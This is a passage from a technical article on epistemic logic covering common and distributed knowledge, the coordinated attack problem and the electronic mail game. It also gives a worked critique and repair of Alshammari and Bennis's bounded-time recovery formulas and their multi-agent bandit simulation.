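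Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. In the grid at step 0, agent 1 knows only that cell 1 is white and agent 2 knows only that cell 3 is white. The worlds that neither can rule out are HHH and HBH, so D_N (H_1 ∧ H_3) is true, although neither agent knows the conjunction. Both agents then learn it by exchanging messages. The colour of cell 2 is not distributed knowledge, so no exchange of messages could reveal it.

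If the relations are reflexive, common knowledge implies every level E_N^k φ, each level implies the one below it, and E_N φ implies D_N φ, which implies φ. Halpern and Moses describe communication as a way of moving facts up this hierarchy. Detecting a deadlock in a network, for instance, turns a fact that was distributed knowledge into one that some processor knows.

Without reflexivity, something can be common knowledge in a group and still be false. In steps 2 to 4 of the grid example, cell 3 has turned black. But every link from the actual world leads to HHH or HBH, and so does every link from those two worlds. H_3 is true in both, so C_N H_3 is true in the actual world even though H_3 is false there.

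### Common knowledge as a fixed point

The definition makes it look as if agents must learn infinitely many facts to gain common knowledge, an appearance that *Common knowledge revisited* calls "inherently infinite". There is also a finite description. If φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge:

C_N φ ≡ E_N (φ ∧ C_N φ)

Common knowledge, C_N φ, is thus a solution for X of the equation X ≡ E_N (φ ∧ X), also called a fixed point. If the relations are reflexive, ⊥ is another solution, because nobody can know a contradiction. C_N φ is the greatest fixed point, which means it is true wherever any other solution is true.

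In a finite model, one can find the worlds where φ is common knowledge by starting with all the worlds and repeatedly keeping only those where everyone knows that φ is true and that the actual world is among those kept so far, until a round removes none. Before the father's announcement, the first round leaves only 11. The second round removes 11 too, because Alice cannot rule out 01 there, so m is not common knowledge in any world. After the announcement, only three worlds remain and m is true in all of them. The first round removes none, so m is common knowledge in all three.

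The fixed point also gives an induction rule for proving common knowledge in one step. If everyone knows φ ∧ ψ whenever φ is true, then ψ is common knowledge whenever φ is true. The rule works because when φ is true, everyone knows φ, so everyone also knows that everyone knows φ ∧ ψ, and so on.

### What the grammar can and cannot express

Alshammari and Bennis's logic can express any fixed level of mutual knowledge, because E_N abbreviates a finite conjunction that the grammar allows. These formulas can be long when written out in full. For example, with two agents, E_N^10 φ contains 1,024 copies of φ. But common knowledge is an infinite conjunction, which the grammar does not allow, and the grammar has no separate operator for it.

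No formula without the operator C_N can express common knowledge. Suppose a formula with at most d nested knowledge operators meant C_N p. Take two systems, each a line of d + 2 worlds in which agent 1 cannot distinguish the first world from the second, agent 2 cannot distinguish the second from the third, and so on, alternating between the two agents. Let p be true at every world in the first system and false only at the last world in the second. Nothing changes over time in either system, so the time operators make no difference. Since the last world is d + 1 links from the first, the formula has the same value at the first world in both systems. But p is common knowledge there only in the first system, so the formula cannot mean C_N p.

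For a single system with s worlds and reflexive relations, E_N^(s−1) φ means common knowledge of φ if φ has no time operators, because every reachable world can be reached in at most s − 1 links. The formula then depends on the size of the system. Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, found that agents that pass on everything they learn can reach only a bounded number of levels of mutual knowledge without reaching common knowledge, although in general no number of levels implies common knowledge.

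The grammar also lacks an operator for distributed knowledge. Goranko and Shkatov include operators for both common knowledge (C) and distributed knowledge (D) for every group of agents, and define individual knowledge as the distributed knowledge of a group with one member.

### A message that may arrive late

Even when every message arrives, uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. In an example from Halpern and Moses, processor R2 sends a message to processor D2, and it is common knowledge that the message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends the message at time t_S, and D2 receives it at t_D. The message does not include the sending time. Let s be "R2 has sent the message".

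D2 knows s from t_D. R2 cannot be sure that the message has arrived until t_S + ε. As far as D2 can tell, the message may have arrived at once, so D2 cannot be sure that R2 knows it has arrived until t_D + ε. R2 must then allow for t_D being as late as t_S + ε, and so on.

| Formula | True from |
|---|---|
| K_D s | t_D |
| K_R K_D s | t_S + ε |
| K_D K_R K_D s | t_D + ε |
| K_R K_D K_R K_D s | t_S + 2ε |
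| K_R K_D repeated k times, then s | t_S + kε |

Each additional "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε, so the agents never reach common knowledge. If ε is one step, E_N^(2k) s becomes true exactly k steps after R2 sends the message. When R2 sends it, ⊤ U_[0,10] E_N^20 s is true but ⊤ U_[0,10] E_N^22 s is false. If the language had a common knowledge operator C_N, ⊤ U_[0,α] C_N s would be false for every deadline α.

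The links between runs explain why. Suppose R2 sends the message at step 0 and it arrives at once. R2 cannot distinguish this run from one where the message arrives at step 1. D2 cannot distinguish that second run from one where R2 sends the message at step 1 and it arrives at once. Repeating this argument links the first run to runs where R2 sends the message later and later, so at any step there are linked runs where R2 has not yet sent anything.

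If the processors share a clock and R2 stamps the message with its sending time t_S, the message becomes common knowledge at t_S + ε. Let φ be "R2 has sent a message stamped t_S, and the time is at least t_S + ε". Whenever φ is true, both processors have seen the message and can read the clock, so both know φ, and φ is common knowledge by the induction rule. A shared clock alone does not break the chain, because D2 still cannot tell when R2 sent the message, and neither does a timestamp if the processors' clocks may disagree. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay. If the message always takes exactly ε, D2 can work out when R2 sent it, and the message becomes common knowledge at t_S + ε even without a timestamp.

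All members of a group must gain common knowledge at the same moment. When φ is common knowledge, each member knows that it is, and an agent's knowledge depends only on its local state. Every member's local state must therefore change at the step when common knowledge begins. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems, which always have some uncertainty about timing, cannot, strictly speaking, gain new common knowledge. The same is true of people, since the muddy children may take slightly different times to understand their father. Halpern and Moses argue that it is still safe to treat his announcement as common knowledge if the children will never encounter anything that contradicts that assumption.

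*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) points out that agents can often gain common knowledge in models with exact clocks and maximum delivery times. Ben-Zvi and Moses (2012), in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, describe the communication this requires. News of an event must reach some agent early enough that this agent's messages are guaranteed to reach every member of the group by the deadline. Suppose agent 1 observes an event at step 0, and its messages may take up to five steps to reach agent 3. If its message to agent 2 happens to arrive at step 1, and agent 2's messages reach everyone within two steps, the event can be common knowledge by step 3 instead of step 5.

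### Coordinated attack

Simultaneous action requires common knowledge. The classic illustration is a problem that Halpern and Moses credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger. The journey normally takes an hour, but the enemy may capture the messenger.

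General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, because otherwise A may not attack. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the latest message does not know whether it arrived.

No protocol can guarantee a simultaneous attack. Suppose one could, and let d be the smallest number of deliveries after which the generals attack. Then d is not 0, since they have no plan to attack if no message arrives. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also have attacked if the enemy had captured the messenger. The other general would then have had to attack too, after only d − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of d.

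*A computer scientist looks at game theory* argues separately that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge and that the generals cannot get it. Common knowledge is required because, under a correct protocol, a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. Whenever both attack, both therefore know it, and the attack is common knowledge by the induction rule.

The second depends on two assumptions about delivery:

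- At any point, it is possible that no further messages will arrive.
- A general who receives nothing during some period cannot rule out that the other general received nothing during that period either.

Halpern and Moses prove that under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then without any messages. The messenger therefore cannot make an attack common knowledge, although a shared clock can make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

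The proof uses only the second assumption, so it also covers messengers who always arrive but may take any length of time. If messengers can disappear, the generals cannot guarantee even the weaker condition that if one attacks, the other eventually will, unless neither ever attacks. Given suitable probabilities of delivery, they can ensure that if one attacks, the other very probably does too.

### Knowing within a window

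Many tasks need only rough simultaneity. The corresponding state of knowledge is ε-common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses build from a weaker version of E_N. The formula E_N^ε φ is true if some interval of length ε contains the present moment and each member knows φ at some point in that interval. The members need not know φ at the same point. C_N^ε φ is then the greatest fixed point of

X ≡ E_N^ε (φ ∧ X)

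R2 and D2 have ε-common knowledge of the message as soon as R2 sends it, because both will know about it within ε, both will know this within the same window, and so on. ε-common knowledge corresponds to actions that all members perform within ε of one another. An unlimited window gives eventual common knowledge, which corresponds to actions that everyone eventually performs. If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, a broadcast produces eventual common knowledge but cannot produce ε-common knowledge.

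Unlike knowledge, the weaker operator can be true of both a statement and its negation. For example, if everyone watches a lamp that is on at step 0 and off at step 1, then with a window of one step, E_N^ε is true of both "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off". If φ stays true once it is true and agents remember everything they have observed, E_N^ε φ is equivalent to E_N φ being true ε steps later. The bounded language can express this with ε nested next operators, so it can also express any fixed number of levels.

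The infinite conjunction of levels is then also equivalent to C_N^ε φ, but in general it is weaker than the fixed point. Only the fixed point ensures that when one agent acts on its knowledge, the others act within the window.

Halpern and Moses also consider agents that use their own clocks. Timestamped common knowledge replaces "everyone knows now" with "everyone knows when their own clock shows T". Suppose a message takes at most ε to arrive and the clocks differ by at most δ. R2 can write the deadline t_S + ε + δ into the message, and each processor will know of the message when its own clock shows that time. Timestamped common knowledge amounts to ordinary common knowledge if the clocks agree exactly, and to δ-common knowledge if they differ by up to δ.

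### Coordinating actions at different times

Other tasks require actions at different times, such as starting one machine three minutes after another. Ben-Zvi and Moses therefore attach a time to each knowledge operator, so that K_⟨i,t⟩ φ means that agent i knows φ at time t. For φ to be common knowledge between agent i at time t and agent j at time t + 3, i must know at t, among other things, that j will know at t + 3 that i knew φ at t. This kind of common knowledge characterises tightly timed response, in which agents react to an event with exact gaps between their actions. Simultaneous action is the case where every gap is zero.

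When a task specifies only the order of actions or the minimum gaps between them, nested knowledge replaces common knowledge. The agent that needs to know about the other's knowledge may not be the one we would expect. Suppose that after a customer pays a deposit, a buyer must sign a contract and a supplier must deliver no more than five days after the signing. The buyer can ensure that the delivery is on time by waiting to sign until it is certain that the supplier will know of the deposit within five days. The supplier cannot ensure this, because news of the signing could take a week to reach it.

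*Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) allows a separate upper limit for each ordered pair of agents. In its example, robot L washes the left side of a car in four minutes and robot R washes the right side in six. Robot D must start drying after both have finished, but no more than five minutes after the first of them finishes. The following limits apply to the robots' start times.

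| If this robot starts at time t | L must start by | R must start by | D must start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | t + 3 | t + 9 |
| R | t + 7 | – | t + 11 |
| D | t − 4 | t − 6 | – |

Timely common knowledge gives each robot its own condition for starting. L's condition is that L knows that the car is here, that R's condition holds no later than three minutes from now and that D's holds no later than nine minutes from now. The conditions for R and D have the same form, with their own time limits. Because each condition refers to the others, Gonczarowski and Moses define all three together, as the greatest fixed point of a system of three equations.

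They prove that in any protocol that meets the limits, no robot can start before its own condition holds. If such a protocol exists, then having each robot start as soon as its condition holds also works, and no protocol with the same communication is faster. Setting every limit to ε gives coordination within a window of ε when each agent acts only once. The limits can also fix an exact gap. If i's start requires j to start at most three minutes later, and j's start requires i to have started at least three minutes earlier, then j starts exactly three minutes after i.

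Timely common knowledge may be available when ordinary common knowledge is not. Suppose each robot notices the car within two minutes of its arrival, without knowing when the others notice it. The arrival might never become common knowledge, but the robots still meet every limit if R starts as soon as it notices the car, L starts one minute after noticing it, and D starts eight minutes after noticing it. If L also started immediately, it could finish four minutes after the car arrived and D could start ten minutes after the arrival, which would be one minute too late.

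A decade later, *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) replaced fixed times with events. If a carrier pigeon is certain to deliver a note in seven to eight hours, the note is common knowledge, in the paper's sense, between the sender when the pigeon is released and the receiver when it arrives. The same idea applies to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one sends the other a messenger who is certain to arrive within two hours. Neither has an accurate clock, so the message does not become common knowledge in the ordinary sense before sundown. But the first general can safely start preparing when he sends the message, and the second when he receives it.

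### The electronic mail game

The coordinated attack problem requires certainty, but people often act when the odds are good. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which players who accept risks still fail to coordinate, even after reaching many levels of mutual knowledge.

Two players each choose A or B. The best joint choice depends on whether the situation is a or b, and b is less likely. The table gives example pay-offs, with player 1's first. Rubinstein requires the loss from choosing B alone (15 in this example) to exceed the gain from coordinating (10).

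| Player 1 | Player 2 | Pay-offs in situation a | Pay-offs in situation b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A | B | 0, −15 | 0, −15 |
| B | A | −15, 0 | −15, 0 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Only player 1 learns the situation directly. If the situation is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and makes a choice.

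If the situation were common knowledge, the players could choose A in a and B in b and always get 10 each. In the actual game, suppose that player 1 chooses A in situation a, where A never does worse than B and sometimes does better. The rest of the argument proceeds one message at a time:

1. If player 2's screen shows 0, the situation is almost certainly a, where player 1 chooses A. Player 2 therefore chooses A.
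2. If player 1's screen shows 1, the situation is b, but no confirmation has come. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that player 2's screen shows 0 is therefore about 50.25%, and in that case player 2 chooses A. Choosing B would give player 1 an average of at most −2.6, while A gives 0.
3. If player 2's screen shows 1, there is the same 50.25% chance that player 1's screen also shows 1 rather than 2, so player 2 chooses A as well.

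The same calculation applies to every later number, so both players always choose A, however many messages get through. If both screens show 17, the players have 33 levels of mutual knowledge that the situation is b, but each still misses the 10 they could have had. Gonczarowski and Moses contrast the electronic mail game, where the players lack even the practical benefits of common knowledge, with the delayed message, where people can behave as if they had it.

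The number of levels is a poor guide to whether players can coordinate. Suppose the computers send only the first message, with no confirmations. If player 2 chooses B on receiving the message, player 1 can choose B in situation b and expect a payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = 9.75. Player 2 does best by choosing B if the message arrives and A otherwise. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, although player 1 does not know that player 2 knows the situation.

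The difference is how confident each player can be about the other. With these pay-offs, choosing B in situation b is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 60% likely to choose it too. After sending a single message, player 1 can be 99% confident that player 2 has received it. With automatic confirmations, the exchange always stops because a message got lost, and each player thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message was the lost one. Game theorists call the relevant condition common p-belief, which replaces "knows" at every level with "gives a probability of at least p". If the loss from choosing B alone were only 5, a probability above one third would be enough, and players could coordinate on B whenever their screens showed at least 1.

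The main reply is that real players do not reason this way. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that someone whose screen showed 17 would choose A, and suggested that intuition differs from the theory because people do not use mathematical induction in everyday reasoning. The argument against B at 17 depends on the argument at 16, and so on back to 0. A player who expects the other to stop after a few of these steps and treat 17 messages as enough proof has good reason to choose B.

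This reply works only if the players do not agree on exactly where the reasoning stops. Suppose both were sure that everyone chooses B from 5 upwards and A below 5. If player 1's screen showed 5, player 1 would think it slightly more likely than not that player 2's showed 4, and would choose A. If player 2's screen showed 5, player 2 would think it slightly more likely than not that player 1's showed 5 rather than 6, and so would choose A too. The threshold would then move to 6, and the same argument would apply again.

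## Stating that a group learns of a change in time and acts on it

Suppose a convoy is driving on a dry road that turns icy at step 0. Every vehicle knew the road was dry, and now each has to learn of the ice in time to slow down. Alshammari and Bennis define this kind of recovery using mutual knowledge and the two bounded time operators.

### The recovery formula

Let φ₁ be the old condition, "the road is dry", and φ₂ the new one, "the road is icy". φ₁ is true before the change, and φ₂ is true from the change onwards. The group recovers its knowledge if this formula is true at the step of the change:

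(¬E_N φ₂) U_[0,α₁] G_[0,β₁) E_N φ₂

Within α₁ steps, every vehicle must know φ₂ and continue to know it for β₁ steps, counting the first. At every step before the first of these, at least one vehicle must not know φ₂.

Alshammari and Bennis explain the left side as everyone still knowing φ₁, but ¬E_N φ₂ requires much less. Some vehicles may already know about the ice while others are unsure. The weaker condition is more useful because news of a change usually reaches some vehicles before others.

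The right side requires only one level of mutual knowledge. That is enough when each vehicle can respond on its own, for example by slowing down, but guaranteeing a simultaneous manoeuvre requires common knowledge.

The formula takes its shape from *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which defines recovery as ¬φ U_[0,α] G_[0,β) φ. The paper uses signal temporal logic, whose atoms compare a measured quantity with a threshold. One of its examples is a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. Requiring the car to always be in its lane is too strict, because a neighbouring vehicle may force it out briefly, but requiring only that it eventually be back in its lane is too weak, because it could drift out again at once.

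Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025) cite this formula in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*. They separately suggest describing recovery as regaining mutual knowledge and durability as keeping it. The time operators in their epistemic language have no bounds, so it cannot express a deadline. Alshammari and Bennis combine the two ideas by replacing φ with E_N φ₂.

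### A recovery that does not last

Let α₁ = 6 and β₁ = 3. Suppose every vehicle knows about the ice at step 3, but a misleading reading causes one of them to lose that knowledge at step 4. Every vehicle knows again from step 5 to step 9.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_N φ₂ | false | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |
| G_[0,3) E_N φ₂ | false | false | false | false | false | true | true | true |

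The formula is false at step 0, as in the example of the radio link that came back for a single step. The lasting recovery at step 5 meets the deadline, but everyone already knows φ₂ at step 3. If the left side were ⊤, the formula would be true.

In a second convoy, nobody knows about the ice until step 5, and everyone knows from step 5 to step 9. This convoy satisfies the formula. The first convoy knows about the ice whenever the second does, and also at step 3, but it does not satisfy the formula, so extra knowledge can make the formula false.

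Chen and colleagues put ¬φ on the left so that only the first recovery counts. The formula is then true exactly when the first recovery comes within α steps and lasts at least β steps. They call the version with ⊤ on the left "stability" and point out that a history can contain several recoveries, any of which may satisfy it, so it is unclear which one to measure.

They report the margins as a pair: how early the recovery came and how much longer than required it lasted. For the first convoy the pair is (6 − 3, 1 − 3) = (3, −2), so it recovered three steps early but its knowledge lasted two steps less than required. In a simulated drone flight with both bounds set to 4 seconds, one delivery requirement has the pair (−0.2, 65.05), so the recovery came 0.2 seconds late and lasted 65.05 seconds longer than required.

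Whether the first recovery should count depends on what the agents do with their knowledge. If the vehicles leave the road as soon as they all know about the ice, a first recovery that does not last is harmful, so ¬E_N φ₂ belongs on the left. If only the lasting result matters, ⊤ is the better choice.

Roads can also freeze more than once. To cover every recovery in an interval, Chen and colleagues suggest putting a "globally" operator in front of the whole formula. For β ≥ 2, however, this forbids any new violation in the interval, even one that the system repairs. At the last step before φ becomes false again, φ is true but lasts only one more step, so the recovery formula is false there. An engineer can avoid this by adding an atom c for "the road has just turned icy" and requiring G_[0,100) (c → R), where R is the recovery formula.

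### Acting on the new knowledge

A vehicle that knows about the ice but does not slow down has not recovered in any useful sense. For each agent i, Alshammari and Bennis use an atom, written opt_i here, that is true when i is following a policy that is best for its own task in the current environment. Let opt be the conjunction of these atoms over all the agents. The requirement for action has the same shape as the one for knowledge:

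(¬opt) U_[0,α₂] G_[0,β₂) opt

The group as a whole recovers if both formulas are true when the change occurs. Since opt concerns each agent's own task, it does not imply that the agents' combined actions are best for the group.

Alshammari and Bennis also define four times that an engineer can measure on a run:

- The knowledge recovery time runs from the change to the first later step at which everyone knows φ₂.
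- The knowledge durability time runs from that step to the next one at which someone does not know φ₂.
- The action recovery time runs from the knowledge recovery to the first step, possibly the same one, at which everyone acts optimally.
- The action durability time runs from there to the next step at which someone does not act optimally.

Each of these times is infinite if the step that would end it never comes.

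### Testing Theorem 1

By Theorem 1 of Alshammari and Bennis, if both formulas are true when the change occurs, then the two recovery times are at most α₁ and α₂, and the two durability times are at least β₁ and β₂.

For knowledge, this is almost right. The until operator guarantees a step within the deadline at which everyone knows φ₂ and goes on knowing it for β₁ steps. The left side rules out any earlier step at which everyone knew φ₂, so durability is measured from this step. If the left side were ⊤, the theorem would fail for the first convoy, whose measured durability is 1 instead of 3.

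The exception is a group that recovers at the moment of the change, perhaps because every vehicle has its own ice sensor. The formula allows this, but the measurement starts one step later. If everyone knows φ₂ for exactly β₁ steps from the change, the formula is true, but the measured durability is β₁ − 1. If β₁ is 1 and the knowledge never returns, the measured recovery time is infinite. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting from the change.

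The part about action has a more serious gap. Both formulas start from the change, but the measured action recovery time starts from the knowledge recovery. Let α₁ = 10, α₂ = 2 and β₁ = β₂ = 1, and consider this run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows φ₂ | false | false | false | true |
| Everyone acts optimally | false | true | false | false |

The knowledge formula is true at step 0, because everyone first knows at step 10, just within the deadline. The action formula is also true, because everyone acts optimally at step 1 and only one such step is required. This could happen if the vehicles try different speeds and all happen to choose the right one at step 1. But nobody acts optimally at step 10 or later, so the measured action recovery time is infinite, although Theorem 1 limits it to 2.

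The proof wrongly treats the step that satisfies the action formula as the action recovery. By definition, the action recovery cannot come before the knowledge recovery, but the action formula does not mention knowledge.

The action formula can also be false for a group that recovers as intended. For example, under the same bounds, everyone might know of the change from step 8 and act optimally from step 9. The measured recovery times are then 8 and 1, both within their limits, but the action formula requires optimal action by step 2, before the group has learned of the change.

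### Repairing the formula

To start the second deadline at the right moment, the action formula can go inside the right side of the knowledge formula:

(¬E_N φ₂) U_[0,α₁] (G_[0,β₁) E_N φ₂ ∧ ((¬opt) U_[0,α₂] G_[0,β₂) opt))

The part in the outer brackets has to be true at the first step when everyone knows φ₂. That step is the knowledge recovery, so α₂ now counts from there. In the run with the lucky guess at step 1, the action formula is false at step 10, which makes the repaired formula false. The repaired formula is true for the group that knows from step 8 and acts from step 9. If the knowledge recovery time also counts from the change, the repaired formula is true exactly when all four measured times meet their limits.

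Measuring the action recovery time from the moment of the change would also make Theorem 1 true for action. But α₂ would then have to include the time the group needs to learn of the change, and a lucky guess would still count as recovery. Even the repaired formula only requires the agents to act well once they know of the change. It does not show that they act well because of what they know, since opt is a plain atom.

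The repair makes the horizon longer. If φ₂ contains no time operators, the two original formulas have horizons α₁ + β₁ − 1 and α₂ + β₂ − 1. Corollary 1 of Alshammari and Bennis states that if the original requirement is false, a violation shows up within

B = max(α₁ + β₁, α₂ + β₂)

steps of the change. This is correct for the original formulas, with one step to spare. The horizon of the repaired formula is

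max(α₁ + β₁, α₁ + α₂ + β₂) − 1

because the action deadline may start as late as α₁ steps after the change. With the bounds from the last example, B is 11 and the repaired horizon is 12. If everyone first knows at step 10, the group has until step 12 to act optimally, so a monitor that stops at step 11 may stop too early.

Alshammari and Bennis use the longer sum elsewhere, when they require successive changes to be more than max(α₁ + β₁, α₁ + α₂ + β₂) steps apart. This spacing is long enough even for a group that uses all the time it has. They call it necessary, but a group that recovers well before its deadlines needs less.

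### What takes up the recovery time

The formulas specify when a group must recover, but not how. Alshammari and Bennis propose a procedure in which recovery has three stages.

1. **Detection.** Each agent predicts its next observation and compares it with the actual one. It suspects a change when the error has exceeded a threshold in enough of the most recent steps, for example in 12 of the last 30.
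2. **Evidence gathering.** Agents that suspect a change compare a list of hypotheses about the new condition. For each pair of hypotheses, an agent keeps a running score of how much better one explains the observations than the other. When one hypothesis leads all its rivals by a chosen margin, the agent announces it.
3. **Message passing.** The announcement spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If agents announce different hypotheses, the one with the most evidence wins, and every agent revises its accessibility relation to match.

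Three assumptions limit the delay. At least one agent detects the change within n steps, every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, and each message takes one step per link and always arrives. Let g be the time from the first detection to the last announcement by an agent that detected the change. Let l be the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. Then

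recovery time ≤ n + g + l

To meet the deadline α₁, the agents can therefore spend at most α₁ − n − l steps gathering evidence. With n = 30 and α₁ = 550, a ring of 12 agents has a longest route of l = 6 links, which leaves 514 steps. A ring of 300 agents has l = 150, which leaves 370. If n + l exceeds α₁, no margin can guarantee that the group meets the deadline.

The bound limits how long the group takes to agree, but the hypothesis it agrees on may be wrong. In this part of their paper, Alshammari and Bennis count recovery as complete when everyone knows the chosen hypothesis, whereas the recovery formula requires everyone to know φ₂, the condition that holds. A convoy that quickly but wrongly agrees that the road is wet would meet the delay bound while E_N φ₂ stayed false.

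After the group agrees on a hypothesis, each agent tries its possible policies and keeps an estimate of how well each one performs, with a margin of error. It adopts a policy once that policy's worst plausible result is better than the best plausible result of any other policy.

### Speed and durability

A larger evidence margin makes recovery slower but makes the chosen hypothesis more likely to be right. An agent that commits too early may have to change its mind again, which shortens the durability time.

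To choose the margin, Alshammari and Bennis multiply the probability of choosing the right hypothesis by the time left before the next change, and look for the margin with the highest product. Suppose changes come 1,000 steps apart and an engineer is considering three margins:

| Margin | Recovery time | Probability of being right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 100 | 0.80 | 720 |
| medium | 200 | 0.95 | 760 |
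| large | 400 | 0.99 | 594 |

The medium margin is best. The large margin's gain in accuracy does not make up for its 200 extra steps of ignorance. The product is the average number of steps for which the group holds the right belief, if a wrong choice counts as zero. The calculation does not include how much harm a wrong belief does, so an engineer might prefer the large margin for an icy road. Alshammari and Bennis also suggest setting a maximum error rate first. Whatever the margin, the recovery must meet α₁ and leave at least β₁ steps before the next change.

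Fast recovery can shorten durability for reasons unrelated to evidence. Bennis and colleagues give the example of solar-powered drones that provide wireless coverage. Moving them quickly after every disruption restores coverage sooner but drains their batteries. A slower response gives the drones time to recharge, so they can provide coverage for longer.

### The simulation

Alshammari and Bennis tested their procedure on a multi-armed bandit problem, in which agents repeatedly choose among actions with unknown pay-outs. There are 16 actions and twelve agents, each linked to two neighbours in a ring. Each action has an average reward between 0.1 and 1.2, and individual rewards vary around it with random noise. At step 1,400 of a 2,500-step run, the averages change so that a different action becomes the best. Each setting had 10 trials, at two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.5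 and 1.0.

In this problem, a world is a list of the 16 average rewards. φ₂ specifies which list is correct after the change, and opt is true when every agent chooses an action with the highest average reward.

The four main methods all use a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the action with the highest plausible average reward given the results so far.

- In Independent-UCB, each agent learns only from its own rewards.
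- In Cooperative-UCB, agents also share their statistics with their neighbours at every step.
- In LightCoop-Kripke, agents learn on their own but use the new procedure to detect changes, and send messages only to announce them.
- In Cooperative-Kripke, agents use the new procedure and also share statistics at every step.

The two UCB baselines adapt to change by gradually discounting old rewards. In the main comparisons, a reward loses 0.2% of its remaining weight at each step, so it keeps about 37% of its original weight after 500 steps. Old rewards therefore influence the agents long after becoming misleading.

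At both noise levels, Cooperative-Kripke recovered fastest, followed by LightCoop-Kripke. Faster forgetting helped Cooperative-UCB recover sooner but made its later choices less reliable, and Cooperative-Kripke still did better. At the lower noise level, however, Cooperative-Kripke sometimes detected a change that had not happened. Because the agents shared information, many of them then started gathering evidence at once, and the total reward fell by 10–25% for about 40–50 steps.

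As expected, larger evidence margins slowed recovery but made knowledge last longer. At the largest margins, the agents kept the right belief until the run ended, so the measured durability was just the time left in the run. The method that recovered sooner therefore also appeared more durable.

The comparison does not isolate what epistemic logic contributes. The agents in the two Kripke methods start with a list of possible worlds that includes the correct one, so they only have to identify it. The baseline agents have no such list and must estimate all 16 averages from noisy rewards. Once the Kripke agents have chosen a world, they also know which action is best, which explains why their action recovery took only a few steps. A program could store the same list and compare the same evidence without using accessibility relations. A fairer test would give the baselines the list too.

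### Recovery times and messages

Alshammari and Bennis then repeated the higher-noise test with groups of different sizes. They added a fast version of LightCoop-Kripke, in which an agent acts on its own evidence as soon as it has enough and revises its choice if it later hears of a better-supported hypothesis. The table gives the results for rings of 10 and 300 agents. Recovery times are in steps, and message counts are totals for the whole group.

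| Method | Recovery time, 10 agents | Messages, 10 agents | Recovery time, 300 agents | Messages, 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-UCB | 1,100 | none | 1,100 | none |
| Cooperative-UCB | 600 | 50,000 | 650 | 1,500,000 |
| LightCoop-Kripke | 400 | 20 | 950 | 54,000 |
| LightCoop-Kripke-fast | 350 | 20 | 410 | 54,000 |
| Cooperative-Kripke | 160 | 50,010 | 150 | 1,581,000 |

Recovery here means that the average reward has returned close to its steady maximum. The table therefore measures how well the algorithms perform, not whether the runs satisfy the logical formulas. Independent-UCB's figure of 1,100 equals the number of steps left after the change, so these agents probably had not recovered when the run ended. Their final average reward was 0.95, compared with about 1.2 for the cooperative methods.

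With 10 agents, LightCoop-Kripke recovers faster than Cooperative-UCB and sends 20 messages instead of 50,000. With 300 agents on a ring, it still sends far fewer messages but takes 300 steps longer to recover. Its final average reward is also lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.20.

Alshammari and Bennis attribute this slowdown to the longer routes that messages must take, but something other than distance must account for much of it. Going from 10 to 300 agents lengthens the longest route by only 145 links, from 5 to 150, while the recovery time grows by 550 steps. In their tests on small-world networks, where a few long-range links keep all the routes short, the recovery time of LightCoop-Kripke still rose from 360 steps to 800. The cause may be that the group waits for the last announcement, which tends to come later when more agents are gathering evidence. The fast version, which does not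 wait, needed only about 400 steps with 300 agents on either type of network.

The number of messages in LightCoop-Kripke also grows faster than the number of agents. Each announcement crosses every link once, and a ring has as many links as agents, so the totals correspond to 2 announcements among 10 agents and 180 among 300. In a large ring, many agents announce the change before they hear that others have. The small-world network of 300 agents needed only 13,086 messages, because the news spread sooner.

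The time limits in the simulation were α₁ = 550, β₁ = 600, α₂ = 174 and β₂ = 436. With 10 agents, LightCoop-Kripke recovers its knowledge and its actions within 400 steps, which is soon enough for the repaired formula. This would fail the original action formula, which requires optimal action within 174 steps of the change. Of the methods in the table, only Cooperative-Kripke recovers that quickly.

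Alshammari and Bennis intended these limits to be achievable within a single run, but α₁ + β₁ is 1,150 and only 1,100 steps remain after the change. A group that recovered its knowledge 520 steps after the change would meet the deadline, but the run would end 580 steps later, too soon to show whether the knowledge lasted for 600 steps. The repaired formula needs up to 1,160 steps, counting the step of the change, so the run would have to be at least 60 steps longer.

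## Detecting hidden faults by a deadline and keeping secrets

The ice in the convoy example stays on the road, so a vehicle that learns of it late still learns something true about the present. But many faults last only a single step, like the ringing phone that an agent out of earshot could only learn about afterwards.

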